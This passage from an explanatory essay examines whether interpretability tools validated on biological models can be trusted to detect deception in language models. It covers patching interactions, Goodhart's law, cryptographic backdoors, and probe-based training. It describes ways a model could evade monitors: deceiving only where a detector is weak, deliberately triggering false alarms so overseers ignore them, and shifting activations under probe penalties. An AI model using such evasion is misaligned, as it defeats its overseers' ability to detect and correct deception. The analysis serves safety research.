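The data came from earlier patching experiments with scGPT on immune, kidney and lung cells, which gave 16 run-pairs to analyse. The lower bound was positive in 10 of them, and the median ratio of $A_{\mathrm{lb}}$ to the size of the total effect was 0.725. Kendiukhov also calculated what share of component pairs could be ranked with confidence despite this bias. The share was 6.7 percent with the assumed bias at its baseline level and 0.3 percent with three times as much.

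One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a component's effect over all combinations of the other components. On simulated data, Shapley values correlated at 0.789 with the true ranking, compared with 0.412 for one-at-a-time scores. But Kendiukhov built the simulation on the same assumptions as the theory, so the result shows only that the theory is consistent. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of components.

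Features also interact. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed related SAE features from Geneformer in pairs and in groups of three. Removing a pair had 74 percent of the summed effect of removing each feature alone, and removing three had 59 percent. The features' effects therefore overlap, so adding them up exaggerates what the group does. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but there was little sign that one feature could fully stand in for another. If it could, removing either alone would do little and removing both would do much more than the sum, yet effects larger than the sum appeared in only 7 of 5,000 cases. This result rests on just eight groups of three.

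### Interactions in language models

Kendiukhov measured the non-additivity of patching only in scGPT, and left open how large it is in language models. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, have since found interactions in several families of language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. They compare putting a corrupted activation into a clean run with putting a clean activation into a corrupted run. If components did not interact, both patches would give a component the same score.

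Call the clean input $a$, the corrupted input $a'$, and the component $M$. Write $Y(a, M(a'))$ for the output when the network runs on $a$ but $M$ has the activation it would have on $a'$. The difference between the two scores is the interaction:

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

For a head with a full backup, the interaction is 1 - 1 - 1 + 0, or -1. Corrupting the head doesn't change the output, but restoring it in a corrupted run brings back the whole output. When the output needs both heads, the interaction is 1 - 0 - 0 + 0, or +1. Corrupting either head destroys the output, and restoring only one has no effect.

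Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both scores. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differ in whether a single word is singular or plural. It was 0.15 on a task where GPT-2 medium has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and 0.10 on a task where GPT-2 XL has to compare numbers.

The choice of prompts alone can make a large difference. On the names task in GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, and 0.509 when it differed more from the original. This is because, mathematically, the interaction can be large only if the change of prompt substantially alters both the component and the rest of the network, and if the later layers respond to these changes nonlinearly.

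The names task also has real backups. Researchers had earlier found heads in GPT-2 that contribute little until someone removes the heads that normally supply the name, and then take over. Standard patching gives these backup heads low scores. Patching in the other direction misses some heads too, because it gives scores near zero to those that matter only when other heads are active. Patching more heads together can have less effect than patching fewer. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the model's preference for the right name fell by less than when they patched only the 26 heads in the known mechanism.

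Tracr turns a short program into a transformer, so researchers can test their methods on a network whose workings they know exactly. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component. A patching method could therefore pass this test perfectly and still rank the heads of GPT-2 badly, because most of the Tracr networks lack the interactions that cause the errors. Single-cell models are better testbeds in this respect, since the non-additivity in scGPT shows that interactions arise there too.

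### Features without a biological label

SAE features are easiest to study when they match an entry in a biological database, but many don't. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, another of Kendiukhov's preprints, covers 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest activation and tested whether they shared an entry in any of five databases more often than chance would predict. Overall, 52.4 percent of Geneformer's features and 31.0 percent of scGPT's had at least one match, and the share in individual layers ranged from 29 to 59 percent.

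This standard is lenient, since one shared entry is enough and the feature can also be active on many unrelated genes. A feature without a match might be noise, a mixture of several concepts, biology missing from the databases, or a step in the network's computation that has no biological name. Kendiukhov found that at least 95 percent of the unlabelled features tend to be active together with labelled ones. But each layer had only 6 to 12 groups of features that tend to be active together, and these groups included nearly all the features, so almost any feature would have shared a group with a labelled one.

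Researchers who study only labelled features may miss important parts of the network. Kendiukhov's earlier work traced the effects of 30 features per layer, chosen from those with the most biological labels. Kendiukhov later traced all 4,065 features that were active often enough in layer 5 of Geneformer, setting each to zero in turn to see which features in three later layers changed consistently and by more than half a standard deviation. This produced 1,393,850 connections, an average of 343 per feature, but 72 features had more than 1,000 each.

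Of the 20 most connected features, 8 (40 percent) had no biological label, so the earlier selection would have excluded them. Kendiukhov calls this annotation bias. But 46 percent of all the traced features lacked a label, so the most connected ones were, if anything, slightly better labelled than average. The result shows that a label is a poor guide to how connected a feature is, not that the most important features are especially likely to lack one. The connections also count effects on other features, measured in just 20 cells, and a feature with many of them need not have a large effect on the model's output.

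### What a readable signal leaves open

Labelled features can also capture less than their labels suggest. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* tests Geneformer's features on cells in which researchers had turned down a single gene. At least one feature changed for 92 of 100 such genes. But among 48 regulator genes in TRRUST, the features that changed corresponded to the gene's known targets for only 3. The features changed with the cell's state but rarely reflected which genes the regulator controls.

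Kendiukhov trained the SAEs on cells from more tissues, and the number rose to 5 of 48. None of the original 3 was among them, which suggests chance variation more than real improvement. TRRUST is incomplete, so the true figure could be higher.

The 23-fold effect of removing features, from the same preprint, comes from comparing averages, which a few very specific features can dominate. Removing the median feature affected matching genes 2.36 times as much as other genes, and for 20 of the 50 features tested, the ratio was below 2. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, so removing a typical feature affected other genes about as much as matching ones. But the scGPT test was flawed, because the original measurements had not been saved and Kendiukhov had to give every gene the same activity value.

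Variance, co-expression and regulation are correlated in gene-expression data. Training rewards Geneformer for accurate predictions, whichever of these it uses, and a tool meant to detect regulation can score well by detecting variance or co-expression instead. The signal a tool reads may therefore not be the one the model relies on, even when nothing in training has caused the two to differ.

A probe for deception in a language model can go wrong in the same way. If the deceptive answers in its training data tend to be longer than the honest ones, the probe may learn to detect length instead of deception. It would then miss short lies and flag long honest answers, even in a model that had never been under pressure to hide what it was doing.

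## How does concealment change what a detector's result means?

A deception probe can learn to detect length instead of deception if the lies in its training data happen to be longer than the honest answers. Its builder can find this error by testing the probe on short lies and long honest answers, and the model under study won't change in response. Concealment causes a different kind of error, because what the detector misses then depends on which detector is in use.

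A detector's accuracy is usually described by its detection rate, the share of deceptive cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of honest cases it flags. Both are averages over a test set, so they depend on the cases in that set as well as on the detector. The same detector can have very different rates on another population of cases.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, and a detector flags 95 of them along with 9 of the 900 honest ones. The developer discards every flagged model, leaving 896 models, of which 5 are deceptive. The deceptive share has fallen from 10 percent to 0.6 percent. But if the developer runs the same detector on the remaining models, it finds none of the 5, because it gives each model the same score as before. Its detection rate falls from 95 percent on the original population to zero on the remaining models, although neither the detector nor any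 of the models has changed.

### Indifferent, selected and informed models

How much a test result says about a new model depends on how that model came to have its internal states.

Nothing that Simon and Zou found could affect ESM-2's weights, so their work could not have trained the model to conceal anything. An interpretability method can still be seriously wrong about such a model, as attention edges were about Geneformer, but a larger or better designed test on the same kind of data will measure those errors.

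A detector's readings can partly shape a model's internal states if developers use them in training. A developer might penalise the model whenever the detector raises an alarm, or retrain every flagged version until it passes. A deceptive model can avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by deceiving in a way the detector misses, so the penalty alone doesn't favour honesty. The model can come to evade the detector without intending to hide or having any information about it, just as bacteria become resistant to a drug without any awareness of it.

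In the invented example, suppose the developer retrains all 104 flagged models instead of discarding them. The 9 honest ones stay honest. Of the 95 deceptive ones, suppose 85 become honest and 10 learn to evade the detector. With the 5 deceptive models the detector missed the first time, the 1,000 models now include 15 deceptive ones, and the detector flags none of them. Discarding the flagged models would have left 5 deceptive ones.

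A third kind of model acts on information about the monitor. This information might come from descriptions of monitoring methods in its training text, or from signs in a prompt that someone is testing it. The model could then change its activations while it deceives, or deceive only where the monitor is weak. Experiments have begun to test how far language models can do this.

The same language model can move from one of these situations to another. A new probe may have no effect on the model when a researcher fits it, but start to affect it once a developer uses the probe in training.

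### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal $G$ but can only act on a metric $M$. For a deception monitor, the goal is honesty and the metric is a reading that shows no deception.

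The regressional form needs nothing more than an imperfect metric:

$$M = G + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random error. Choosing the cases with the highest $M$ favors both high $G$ and large positive errors. If $G$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a case that scores 4 units above average on the metric is on average only 2 units above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. This form affects even tests on indifferent models, because the best of several scores is partly luck. Simon and Zou guarded against it by checking their matches on the other half of the proteins.

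The severity of this problem depends on how often large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model and finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. If extreme errors are much more common, so that the error's distribution has a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. The cleanest readings would then tend to come from the less honest models. An average error rate can't rule this out, because it gives little information about rare large errors.

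Extremal failures occur when selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. If training drives a probe's score far below any value in the probe's test data, nobody has checked what a score in that range means.

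In the causal form, someone changes the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes an example in language models. Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a second network that scores its answers in place of human judges. If good answers in the data tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Training against the deception probe that detects length could likewise make a model's lies shorter without making the model more honest.

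The adversarial form involves an agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more others will be tempted to corrupt it. Their simplest model is

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

The regulator's metric $M_R$ is its goal $G_R$ plus some other quantity $X$. The agent sees which metric the regulator has chosen and then favours cases where its own goal $G_A$ and $X$ are both high. When the regulator later selects cases with a high $M_R$, it favours high $X$ and so serves the agent's goal without meaning to.

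Suppose a detector misses deception in 5 percent of situations, and a model can recognise those situations and deceives only in them. The detector would miss every one of the model's deceptions, even though a test on deceptive answers from a random sample of situations would still give a detection rate of 95 percent.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is very broad, and that it is defined by the presence of an agent while the regressional and extremal categories are defined statistically. The objection is fair, and it explains why the categories overlap, since an adversary can produce any of the other failures, for example by steering a monitor into a range that nobody tested. The presence of an agent still matters because it makes past error rates a poor guide to future ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how the gap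 between a reward model and its goal grows as training continues, using models in 2022 that were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model. It warned that the pattern may break down once models have that ability.

### What a clean result and an alarm are worth

The effect of concealment on a detector's results can be worked out with some illustrative numbers. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of deceptive cases when nothing is concealed from it, and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Let $q$ be the share of deceptive cases that are concealed. To the detector these look like honest cases, so it flags them only at the false-alarm rate. Its overall detection rate is then

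$$d = 0.95(1-q) + 0.01q$$

Suppose also that before the test there is a 10 percent chance that the model is deceptive. Bayes' rule gives the chance after each result:

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.1(1-d)}{0.1(1-d) + 0.9 \times 0.99}$$

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.1\,d}{0.1\,d + 0.9 \times 0.01}$$

If 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive and $q$ is 0.5, the detector flags 48 of the deceptive models and misses 52. It also flags 9 of the 900 honest models and clears the other 891. So 84 percent of the flagged models (48 of 57) are deceptive, as are 5.5 percent of the cleared models (52 of 943).

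| Share concealed ($q$) | Detection rate | Chance of deception after a clean result | Chance of deception after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 85.6% | 1.6% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 5.5% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 10.4% | 9.1% | 54% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10% |

Concealment weakens a clean result as evidence much faster than it weakens an alarm. When one deceptive case in ten is concealed, the chance of deception after a clean result nearly triples, while the chance after an alarm hardly changes. When half are concealed and the initial chance of deception is 10 percent, a clean result lowers it only to 5.5 percent, while an alarm still raises it to 84 percent.

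An alarm multiplies the odds of deception by $d/0.01$, which is 95 with no concealment and 48 when $q$ is 0.5. A clean result multiplies them by $(1-d)/0.99$, which is about 1/20 with no concealment and about 1/2 when $q$ is 0.5. An alarm remains strong evidence mainly because honest models still rarely cause one, but a clean result is strong evidence only if the detector rarely misses deception, and it is likely to miss any case that is concealed.

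A more sensitive detector does little to help. If it caught 99.9 percent of unconcealed cases instead of 95 percent, the chance of deception after a clean result, with $q$ at 0.5, would fall from 5.5 percent to 5.3 percent. Even a detector that caught every unconcealed case could not bring it below

$$\frac{0.1\,q}{0.1\,q + 0.9}$$

which is also 5.3 percent when $q$ is 0.5. Repeating the test runs into the same limit if a model that conceals its deception does so every time. Without concealment, two independent clean results would reduce the chance of deception to about 0.03 percent. With half of the deceptive models concealing, ten clean results in a row would still leave it at 5.3 percent.

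An alarm keeps its value under the concealment in the example because the false-alarm rate stays at 1 percent. If honest models began to set off alarms in 10 percent of cases, perhaps because training had changed their activations, the chance of deception after an alarm would be only 51 percent, even with nothing concealed. An informed model might also set off the monitor on purpose while doing nothing wrong, so that people would learn to ignore it.

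A test on biological models can't estimate $q$, because $q$ is zero there by construction. A protein model has no reason to hide a binding site from an SAE. A bigger test set makes the estimates of the other two rates more precise, but Goodfire's test on 839,000 genetic variants contains no more information about $q$ than a test on 50 would. At best, biological validation supplies the 95 percent and the 1 percent in the example, and even these have to carry over to a different kind of network and a different kind of concept. Someone who interprets a clean result from a language model with only those two numbers is using the top row of the table, which may not be the right one.

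### Is concealment just another distribution shift?

Accuracy tends to drop when new data differ from the test data, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. One could argue that a population with concealed cases is just another example, since $q$ describes a difference between two populations. Tests on biological models already cover some kinds of shift, as when Goodfire left whole branches of the bacterial family tree out of the fitting. A method that keeps working under many such shifts might also keep working under concealment.

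But the left-out bacteria did not evolve to be hard for Goodfire's method. Suppose a detector fails in one situation out of 10,000. An ordinary shift in the data may make those situations more or less common, and further testing will reveal the new rate. But if a model can recognise those situations and misbehaves only in them, the detector misses all of the misbehaviour, however rare the situations are. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) makes a similar distinction about training, where current methods are good at improving a model's average performance but offer no good guarantee about its worst case.

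Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn the difference into a game. It concerns backdoors, changes to a model that make it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. The attacker knows the defender's strategy, and play goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input $x^*$ from that distribution as the trigger.
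3. The attacker builds a second function $f^*$, which gives a different answer from $f$ on the trigger but disagrees with it on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to work out which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can almost always win if $\varepsilon$ is small enough compared with the complexity of the functions the attacker may use. But if the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could in general do no better than guess, because the attacker could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they differ.

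A randomly chosen trigger is closer to ordinary shift, and a trigger chosen by the attacker is closer to an informed model. In the game, whether defence is possible can depend on who picks the trigger, even when the two functions differ equally rarely. The game doesn't measure how often real models conceal anything. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that ordinary training is not an adversary. An unconstrained attacker always wins such a game, and any constraint that researchers impose may be unrealistic.

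Tests under ordinary shift are still worth running, because a detector that fails on unfamiliar cases where nothing is concealed is unlikely to do better on cases where something is. But $q$ is still unknown if the detector passes.

### Does full access rule out hiding?

Researchers can read all of a neural network's weights, activations and attention patterns, whereas someone questioning a human suspect can't record every neuron. They can also rerun the network as often as they like and change any number in it, which biologists can't do with a living cell. Goodfire's essay on optimism concludes that whatever happens in a model is "fully observable if we just knew how to look". On this view, any deceptive plan in a model would be somewhere researchers could observe it.

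The record contains every activation, but finding hidden reasoning in it depends on knowing how to look. Someone who intercepts an encrypted letter has every character and still can't read the message. In the worked example, the detector had access to every activation even in the cases it missed, so the share $q$ measures failures to interpret activations rather than failures to obtain them.

Cryptographers have shown that this gap can be very hard to close. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) give the example of a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The seller has built in a backdoor, so a tiny change to the address on any return, such as a different abbreviation of "Street", makes the model approve that return. Finding the right change requires a secret key, which the seller can use to help tax evaders for a fee.

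Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a malicious developer can, in some cases, plant a backdoor that nobody can detect without breaking standard cryptography. For one type of model, this holds even when the defender can inspect all the weights, so full access doesn't rule out concealment in principle. The proof concerns a developer who tampers with a particular training method, and it doesn't estimate how likely ordinary training is to produce anything similar.

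A monitor has an easier task than the defender in that proof, because it only has to judge the input in front of it. Even so, Christiano and colleagues show that under certain cryptographic assumptions, if the attacker can use any reasonably small circuit, no defender with realistic computing time can do noticeably better than guessing in their game. Such circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. The Alignment Research Center thinks training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction, but points out that most trained networks are already largely unreadable to the people who study them, so a network can be hard to read even if nobody tried to hide anything in it.

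The newest result, from *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), is more encouraging for defenders. It concerns backdoors planted only through the labels of training examples. The attacker labels the examples using a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, then trains the model on them. Kaneko proves that a defender with full access to the model and as many representative labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule, because the defender can repeat the training that learned it. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from such examples.

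Kaneko also tested three published attacks designed to evade particular detectors. The defender reconstructed their rules about as accurately as the attacker had planted them. Evading one detector is therefore much easier than hiding information from every method, and a low detection rate for one probe doesn't show that the information can't be recovered.

A detector also needs labelled examples, which access to the weights doesn't supply. In one experiment, Kaneko's defender obtained them from the backdoored model, using a tool that searches for inputs likely to set off the backdoor. This worked for triggers made of a few required strings, but usually failed when the trigger needed ten. The search was also easier than an audit for deception would be, because the defender knew the exact phrase that the backdoor made the model produce. An auditor looking for strategic deception has no fixed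 phrase to search for, and labelling a case as deceptive requires facts about the model's beliefs and goals, which are hard to establish.

Some defences use the model's structure instead of examples. Christiano and colleagues describe one for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. An input that needs an unusually long series of questions is suspicious, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit deep in the tree. Interpretability works here as its advocates hope, on a model simple enough to read. Christiano and colleagues say that such defences are still lacking for richer models.

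Goldwasser and colleagues describe methods that can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. The methods need no access to the model's weights, but they work only when the correct answers follow certain fairly simple mathematical patterns. Nobody has shown that honest answers in open conversation follow such patterns.

Developers can also use the record of how they trained the model. In the cryptographic construction by Christiano and colleagues, a defender who saw the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger. The Alignment Research Center suggests that information about training might similarly help to detect deception in a model whose weights are hard to read. A complete record would at least show whether a particular monitor's readings had influenced training, and so whether the model had been selected on them. It would be harder to tell from the record what the model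 had learned about monitors from its training text.

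## What could make a language model's activations misleading?

In experiments, researchers have deliberately changed a language model's activations so that monitors miss a behaviour that persists, though the effect has limits and somewhat reduces the model's performance. This shows that obfuscated representations are possible, but not how often they would arise by accident. An auditor also needs to know whether ordinary development could produce them. That might happen if training uses a monitor's readings, or if the model can change its own activations without such training.

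### Probes as rewards

Developers have a reason to train on a model's internals. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so every response needs a score. A computer can score a program by running it, but checking the facts in a biography takes a person or a second model with web search, which is slow and expensive. If the model's activations already differ between true and false claims, a probe can use that difference to score responses cheaply.

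At Goodfire, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this on hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact. They worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, searched the web and marked the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or unsupported. Prasad and colleagues trained probes to predict such labels from Gemma's activations, then used them as follows:

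1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma receives a separate prompt that asks it to keep the claim, retract it or correct it.
3. A third probe scores retractions, and a fourth scores corrections.
4. The original Gemma rates whether the response is readable and on topic. The reward is the product of these ratings and the probe's score.

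Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

Changes in Gemma's unaided answers accounted for only 10 points of the reported 58 percent cut in hallucinations. Another 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The last 13 came from fixing individual claims. The full cut also depended on having Gemma write 32 versions of each retraction or correction and using the probes to select one. Untrained Gemma achieved a cut of roughly 31 percent when it used the same monitoring probes and inserted its own corrections, so about half of the improvement required no training against a probe.

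### What a frozen copy prevents

A model whose own activations determine its reward can raise its score by writing better corrections or by writing the same corrections with different activations. To block the second method, Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy of Gemma with its weights from before training. They ran the text written by the model in training through this copy and applied the reward probes to the copy's activations.

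The usual rule for reinforcement learning shows why this matters. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that it writes response $y$, training changes the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward and $R$ is the reward for one response. Training treats the reward as a plain number, so it never works backwards through the probe to find activations that would score better. But if the probe reads the model's own activations, two versions of the model can write the same $y$ and receive different rewards, and training can still favour the version that the probe misreads. If the probe instead reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model, $R$ depends only on the text.

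The model could still learn to write text that scores well without being accurate. Prasad and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that the trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not cut its errors by claiming less. Gemini chose the trained model's answer in 50.9 percent of 1,000 comparisons, which suggests that quality had not suffered. But Gemini 2.5 Pro both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final answers, so an error it makes consistently could have gone undetected at both stages, although Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand.

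Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. The probes chose the best of 32 interventions, and their success rates were almost the same whether they read the frozen copy's activations or the trained model's. *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on Goodfire's website, calls the work "only a first data point" and concludes that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations. The experiment doesn't really compare the two, because using the frozen copy removed any reward for changing representations. It shows that probes can still work after training when the model gains nothing by altering the activations they read. They accept that more training might produce a different result.

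A probe on a frozen copy also can't detect anything about the trained model that the text leaves out, because the copy's activations depend only on the text it processes. This matters little for hallucinations, where the false claim is in the text. But a deceptive plan may leave no trace in the text, and finding such a plan is the main reason to read a model's activations.

People can also check for hallucinations independently by looking up the facts. That check was necessary here because the monitoring probes caught only 56 percent of the false claims in the trained model's answers, so a drop in alarms alone would not have shown that the model had become more accurate. If developers rewarded a model for low scores on a deception probe, they would have no comparable way to confirm that it had become more honest.

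### Checking with held-out probes

Goodfire's test after training used the same probes that had supplied the reward. A held-out monitor, which plays no part in training, provides a better check. If the training probe stops flagging the behaviour but the held-out monitor still flags it, the behaviour has probably survived in a form the training probe misses. If both stop, either the behaviour is gone or both monitors miss it.

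Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, ran this check on Gemma 3 1B, a small model that had not been through safety training. They gave it toxic comments from online discussions and asked it to reply. A separate text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not, and they used the labels to train probes on the model's activations. They then fine-tuned the model using either one or ten probes and held out two more. After fine-tuning, they fitted two new probes to the fine-tuned model.

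They tried two kinds of training. In preference training, the model wrote five replies to each comment, and the probe picked the least and the most toxic. Training then made the model favour the first over the second. As a comparison, Wehner and Fritz repeated this with the text classifier picking the replies and no probe involved. In the other kind, the model learned to predict the toxic comments themselves, as it might if a developer trained it on unfiltered social media, with a penalty from the probe:

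$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(\mathbf{h})$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the text. In the second, $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's average activation, $p_{\text{probe}}$ is the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns to it, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In preference training, the probe only selects texts, but training with this penalty can reduce it by changing $\mathbf{h}$ directly, whether or not the model's replies become less toxic.

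Before training, 22 to 23 percent of replies were toxic. The table gives the rate after training, followed by the AUROC of each set of probes. "Training probes" are those that supplied the signal in the runs that used one.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
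| Preference, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Preference training with probes reduced toxicity, and held-out probes could still distinguish toxic replies from harmless ones. Wehner and Fritz suggest that this training encourages the model to keep the distinction in its activations, because the model has to use it to favour one reply over the other.

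The penalty reduced toxicity less and weakened detection slightly more. The toxic share was 35 percent with the penalty and 38 percent without it, while the AUROC of the single training probe fell from 0.974 to 0.942. A new probe reached 0.973, so the information about toxicity was still in the activations, but the old probe no longer detected it as well. Wehner and Fritz call this partial evasion.

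Scores were lowest in the run that used no probe in training, only preference training with the text classifier. The held-out probes scored 0.866 afterwards, and new probes scored 0.770. Ordinary training on text may weaken a probe even when nothing rewards the model for evading it. Or training may have removed the obvious cases and left borderline ones, which are harder for any probe to classify. Either way, a developer can't assume that a probe tested before a round of training works as well afterwards.

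All of these differences are uncertain. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between 11 and 14 percent is three replies. They also can't tell whether preference training removed the model's toxic reasoning or only stopped it from appearing in the replies.

AUROC can also miss a practical problem, because it depends only on how a probe ranks the replies. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty lowered the probe's scores for all replies and left their order mostly unchanged. A deployed monitor raises an alarm only when a score passes a fixed threshold. If every score falls, the monitor misses more toxic replies, even if the AUROC stays the same. Resetting the threshold requires new labelled examples, which are easy to get for toxicity but hard to get for deception.

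A held-out probe is a more useful check the more it differs from the probes used in training. Wehner and Fritz measured the similarity between their ten training probes on a scale where 1 means two probes use the same direction in the activations and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The average was 0.25, which they describe as diverse. But with roughly a thousand numbers in each activation, the similarity between two random directions would typically differ from 0 by only about 0.03, so these probes overlap considerably. The held-out probes also used the same kind of comments, layer and source of labels. A change that evades one of these probes could easily evade the others. A monitor built with another method, on other data, would be a more demanding check.

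### The dispute over training on internals

Even if such training works, some people think developers should avoid it. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes two of them in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in 2025 that developers should never use what he calls "the Most Forbidden Technique", which is training a model on what interpretability reveals about how it produced its output. He thinks they should train only on the final output.

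Critics of Goodfire's research worry about more than Goodhart's law. Developers can usually discover the damage from a poor training signal by other means, but a signal from interpretability comes from the tool they would use to look for that damage. The critics therefore want developers to keep a model's internals out of training, as they would test data, since they already train on outputs and sometimes on written reasoning. Some critics also doubt that companies would wait for proof that their monitors still worked before adopting a technique that appeared to solve a problem.

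Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Google DeepMind paper on deception detectors, defends research on using a model's internals as a training signal. He points out that all training relies on imperfect stand-ins for what developers want, including people's ratings of a model's answers. He sees no principled reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals, and thinks experiments should settle the matter. He also thinks developers might be able to specify some goals better using internals than outputs, such as that a model should behave well for the right reasons and not just because it has noticed a test. Nanda doubts that the held-out test is as valuable yet as critics suggest, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. He has not concluded that companies should use the technique on their most capable models.

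The earlier example of 1,000 models supports both the defenders and the critics. Discarding every flagged model cut the deceptive share from 10 percent to 0.6 percent, but the detector could find none of the deceptive models that remained. Training against a probe can likewise reduce deception while leaving the probe unable to detect the rest. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether some other monitor can find the remaining deception.

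For this reason, defenders of the practice attach conditions to it. The most important is to keep some monitors out of training, choosing ones that are unlikely to fail when the training monitor does. Another is to use the same probe throughout training. A developer who fits a new probe every hundred steps penalises each new representation of the behaviour that a probe can detect, and may end up with a model in which no probe of that type can detect it. If the training probe stays fixed, a new probe fitted afterwards may still work, as one did for Wehner and Fritz.

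The desired behaviour should also be easier for the model to learn than evasion. Hallucinations are a favourable case, because a model can nearly always express uncertainty instead. A model that gets more reward by deceiving people has no equally easy alternative.

Byrnes defends a narrower form of training on internals than his essay's title might suggest. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that the straightforward version is "almost definitely a very bad idea" for language models, unless interpretability one day becomes good enough to detect every bad thought. He is interested in a design modelled on the brain. People feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something in their learned picture of the world. Byrnes regards this as a natural form of training on internals.

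Byrnes argues that the brain avoids the obvious failure because it stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. The reward system reads the beliefs, but the reward changes the desires, so it doesn't directly push the beliefs into a form that the reward system can't read. Language models don't have this separation. Byrnes concedes that even in the brain-like design, a deceptive plan that happens not to trigger the alarm would earn a reward, and the system would repeat it.

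Goodfire's frozen copy resembles this design in one respect, because the reward can't change the activations that the reward probe reads. But a monitor meant to catch hidden deception has to read the trained model itself, and the method doesn't keep that model's activations fixed.

### Can language models control their own activations?

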